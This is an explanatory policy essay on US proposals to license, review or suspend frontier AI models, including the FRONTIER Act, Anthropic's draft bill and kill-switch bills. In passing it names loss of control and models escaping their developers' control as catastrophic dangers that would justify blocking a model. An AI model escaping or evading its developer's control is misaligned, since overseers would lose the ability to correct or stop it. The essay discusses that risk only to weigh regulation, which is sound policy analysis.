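Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, compared algorithms to medicines in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how well people could predict and explain what they did. Most would face light duties such as disclosure, but the agency could keep the most opaque and dangerous ones off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective.

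At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a company released a model widely. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework, never enacted, under which an independent body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

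Anderljung and colleagues, writing in the same year, relied mainly on safety standards, registration and reporting. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, much as Tutt would require permission only in the most dangerous cases. Altman moved further away from requiring permission. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that mandatory government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

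### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The developer would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks before or at release, but would not have to wait for a response.

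The bill would place more duties on larger developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation, but the models themselves would not need a licence.

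The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that only the largest developers would have an outsider judge whether their safety practices are adequate. Yearly audits of other developers would check only whether they follow their own frameworks, though the government would set minimum requirements for those frameworks.

The verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can estimate those probabilities reliably. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a reason to be careful, but each developer would still choose its own verifier.

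The bill would also give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk that the model would contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew the final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in federal court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

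Because of these time limits, an order lapses unless the department renews it, and the model can then return to use. This protects developers from indefinite suspension, but an understaffed department could lose control of a dangerous model by missing a renewal date. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, already raises concerns about staffing. The EPA had the same staffing problem with new chemicals after 2016.

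The government could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model may eventually fall below 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could then extend the law to cover it.

The emergency power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make the June order against Anthropic harder to repeat. But the Commerce Department based that order partly on the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, and a future administration could give that reason again.

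### Anthropic's comparison with aviation

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants rules modelled on the FAA. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, he argues that outsiders should test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He says Anthropic had favoured transparency laws until then because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and rules written too early could have missed the main ones.

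The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is much less like aviation than the comparison suggests. Airliners need the FAA's permission to fly, but under one approach in the framework, a model could go out unless an agency found one of four faults:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports or outside evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
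- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

The agency could not act on its own view of the danger. This limit would make arbitrary decisions less likely, but a mistaken evaluator could leave officials unable to act.

Anthropic then circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated research,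 the fourth danger on Amodei's list, would not be grounds for blocking a model.

If an evaluator found that a model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, but nobody knew of anyone trying to make one, officials would first have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, perhaps when the model was already on sale. The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk, but it lets the secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards.

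The draft upset some of Anthropic's usual allies. The journalist Shakeel Hashim complained that evaluators could certify themselves (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Under the draft, developers could pay evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result. In its own June framework, Anthropic had warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested assigning evaluators at random. Bullock still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

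Anthropic has an interest in making models hard to suspend, since the government suspended two of Anthropic's in June. But the suspension is also the best argument for involving a judge, because the Commerce Department never published its evidence and a court would have made it produce some. A compromise that Anthropic mentioned in June would let officials restrict a model temporarily, but the restriction would end unless a court upheld it within a set period.

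Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's framework, drew a similar objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal described overriding state law in far more detail than the methods, thresholds and assessors the federal system would need. If Congress passed such a plan, developers could escape the state rules before the federal ones were working.

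### Proposals that would make developers wait

The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November, would require the government to review covered AI models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each model before release and again after a substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

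This is closer to the American drug law of 1938 than to the FDA's present system. Officials could block a release, but only within 60 days. That deadline would help the law survive a free-speech challenge. However, understaffing at the NSA would put public safety at risk, because the models that are hardest to evaluate are the most likely to need more than 60 days.

A proposal in the Senate would have given the government 45 days of access to a model before release, but the Senate blocked it. Such access only delays a model unless officials can also act on what they find. Senate sponsors have tried to pass AI bills quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. A Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill by Democrat Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

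Three senior senators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, have worked on a broader bill. It would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could block some models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

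Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that developers fund a private standards body modelled on FINRA. TechCentral, a South African technology site, reports that developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, this voluntary notification would become an approval requirement, and a model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States. Most of the standards body's board would be independent experts, and start-ups and universities would be exempt.

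Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's plan, Elon Musk called it a good starting point, and Altman signalled support, despite what he had told the Senate a year earlier. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". Companies may find it easier to endorse the voluntary stage than to accept the binding one later, and the plan leaves them a say in the body that would decide when the tests are good enough.

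Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal comes closest to licensing AI companies themselves. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would last ten years. Companies would also have to show that high-risk systems are safe in government testing facilities and get approval before releasing them, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan, noting that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before doing business.

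Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so requiring it to approve each large company seems likely to cause long delays. The requirement would also give companies a strong reason to lobby members of Congress. The authority that Jayapal proposes for smaller companies could handle large ones too, which would avoid much of this problem.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants developers to prove that a model is safe before release, as drug companies must. Taken literally, this would keep every frontier model off the market, because no existing test can prove that a model is safe. The FDA itself approves drugs with known dangers if the benefits to patients outweigh them, and an AI regulator would similarly have to judge how much risk to accept.

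The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act would instead apply after release. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. Because of these two limits, it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed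 its part in that breach. The FRONTIER Act probably would have covered the breach, because it counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident.

| Proposal | What it covers | Wait before release | If officials do nothing | Who can stop a model | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations | None | The model goes out | Commerce secretary, before or after release; hearing, then federal court | In a House committee; Trahan is revising it |
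| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | None | The model goes out | A federal judge, before or after release, if the Commerce Department asks | Private draft under revision |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | The most advanced models | Not settled | Not settled | The government; challenge in federal court | Talks stalled in September |
| American AI Security Act | Models defined by Commerce Department rules | 30 days, or up to 60 | The model goes out after the deadline | The NSA, through its recommendations | In House committees |
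| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier models from any country | Up to 30 days | At first the model goes out; later it needs a pass | The standards body, once its tests are binding | Proposal |
| Jayapal's charters | AI companies and high-risk systems | Until approval | The product stays off the market | Federal officials before release; inspectors afterwards | Framework without a bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned $500 million in a year | None | The model goes out | Department of Homeland Security, after an incident | In a House committee |

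### The case against asking permission

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has argued against rules of this kind for more than a decade. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He believes that planning around the worst outcomes prevents a society from reaching the best ones. In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he applied this argument to AI, favoring voluntary standards combined with existing law, including lawsuits, consumer protection and product recalls.

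His argument is strongest for a technology with many uses. An agency that blocks a drug deprives patients with one disease of a treatment, and they may know what they are missing. Blocking a general-purpose model also prevents uses that nobody has thought of yet, so the agency's mistakes are nearly invisible and nobody lobbies to correct them. Existing law can deal with each harmful use as it appears, using evidence of what happened instead of forecasts.

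But lawsuits and recalls work only if the harm is small enough to compensate and the product can be withdrawn. Thierer's principle also allows an exception for serious harm, and supporters of approval think a few frontier models fall under it. The disagreement is therefore partly about who bears the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act would put that burden on officials, which is closer to Thierer's principle than to the FDA's.

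Senator Rand Paul raised a related objection in September when he blocked a bill by fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required a kill switch in advanced models. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Lawmakers can address this worry by defining the covered models narrowly, and most of the bills above cover only very expensive ones. Paul proposed that a committee study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

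David Sacks puts more weight on competition at home and abroad. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which he signed with two other officials while he was Trump's AI adviser, argues that AI is too important to burden with bureaucracy at this early stage and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. In an October 2025 post on X, he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and said the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. Anthropic has since proposed rules that would apply only to very large developers, including itself. This weakens his accusation, although a very large developer could still benefit if a weaker federal law replaced the state laws.

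Sacks also defended the June order that took Anthropic's models offline. His position is consistent if he objects to reviewing every model but accepts action against one officials believe is dangerous. Officials would still need to learn of the danger, as they did in June from Amazon. A government that relies on tips from a developer's business partners will miss some dangers that a required filing would reveal.

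### How much of a lead a review would cost

Critics argue that a review would slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the gap is a rough measure of the American lead.

| Length of review | Share of a four-month lead |
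|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% |
| 45 days | 37% |
| 60 days, the most the American AI Security Act allows | 49% |
| 8 months, the FDA's target for priority drugs | 200% |

A review as long as the FDA's would be too slow for anyone who wants American models to stay ahead. A 30-day review is harder to judge. If it delayed every American release by a month, the lead in released models would shrink from four months to three. The lead wouldn't keep shrinking with each new model, because developers can work on the next one while officials review the last. It would shrink further only if the delay also slowed development, for instance by cutting the revenue that pays for it.

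The comparison has several limits. Epoch's estimate compares open models with closed ones, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. It also measures performance on tests, which may be a poor guide to military use or to which products businesses choose. A developer can use its model internally during a review, so delaying public release need not delay the country's most advanced capability. Developers could also run much of their own safety testing during the same 30 days, which would shorten the added delay. Chinese developers, meanwhile, need their government's acceptance before offering a chatbot to the public in China.

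Delaying a release could slightly slow developers who are behind, because some train their models on a better model's answers, which they can't collect until they have access to it. Nobody has measured how much of the progress in open models comes from training on other models' answers.

The same four months also limit what an American veto can achieve. If the government blocked a closed model because it could help attackers, an open model with similar abilities might appear about four months later, perhaps in a country that ignores American rules. Defenders could use the time to repair their software, but the danger would remain. Hassabis wants his tests to cover models from every country, though TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part. A veto would be more useful if the danger came from the model itself, such as a tendency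 to escape its developer's control, because a rival's model might not have the same flaw.

Unpredictable rules may do more damage than short reviews. A company that builds its products on an American model can plan for a launch that comes a month late more easily than for losing a model it already uses, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August that sudden, unexplained restrictions could push customers towards Chinese open models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They used competition with China as an argument for a law.

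### What the polls ask

Polls show that Americans are worried about AI, but few include a question about whether a company should need permission to release a model. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI had been developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Someone could give that answer and still prefer lawsuits, disclosure or a complete ban to approval before release. In an exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This is even weaker evidence of their views on approval, since many people object to data centres because of electricity prices.

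Poll questions that mention the FDA come closer to measuring support for approval before release. In a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, 55% of Americans favoured and 41% opposed having a federal agency regulate the use of AI similarly to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked a similar question a few months later and estimated that 70% would say yes and 21% no. Public concern grew quickly in those months, but the two groups also used different samples and wording, so the difference may not reflect a real change in opinion. Both questions are about regulating AI in general, so someone who trusts the FDA might say yes without thinking about a delay before each new model is released.

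A 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, found that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. This shows clear support for requiring proof of safety first, but the question was about AI more powerful than most of these bills are meant to regulate. The same year, Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Gallup's question at least included a drawback, but a better test of support for approval would describe a 30-day review, explain what happens if officials miss the deadline, and offer notification as an alternative.

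### The votes in Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Trahan has outlined a version of the FRONTIER Act that would leave stricter state laws in place and, according to Politico, require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the original bill in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the session ends on 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

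*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest had failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law. Trump may prevent even a modest federal law. He said in September that existing powers were enough, which suggested that he would veto new rules for AI companies. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted to override, about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.
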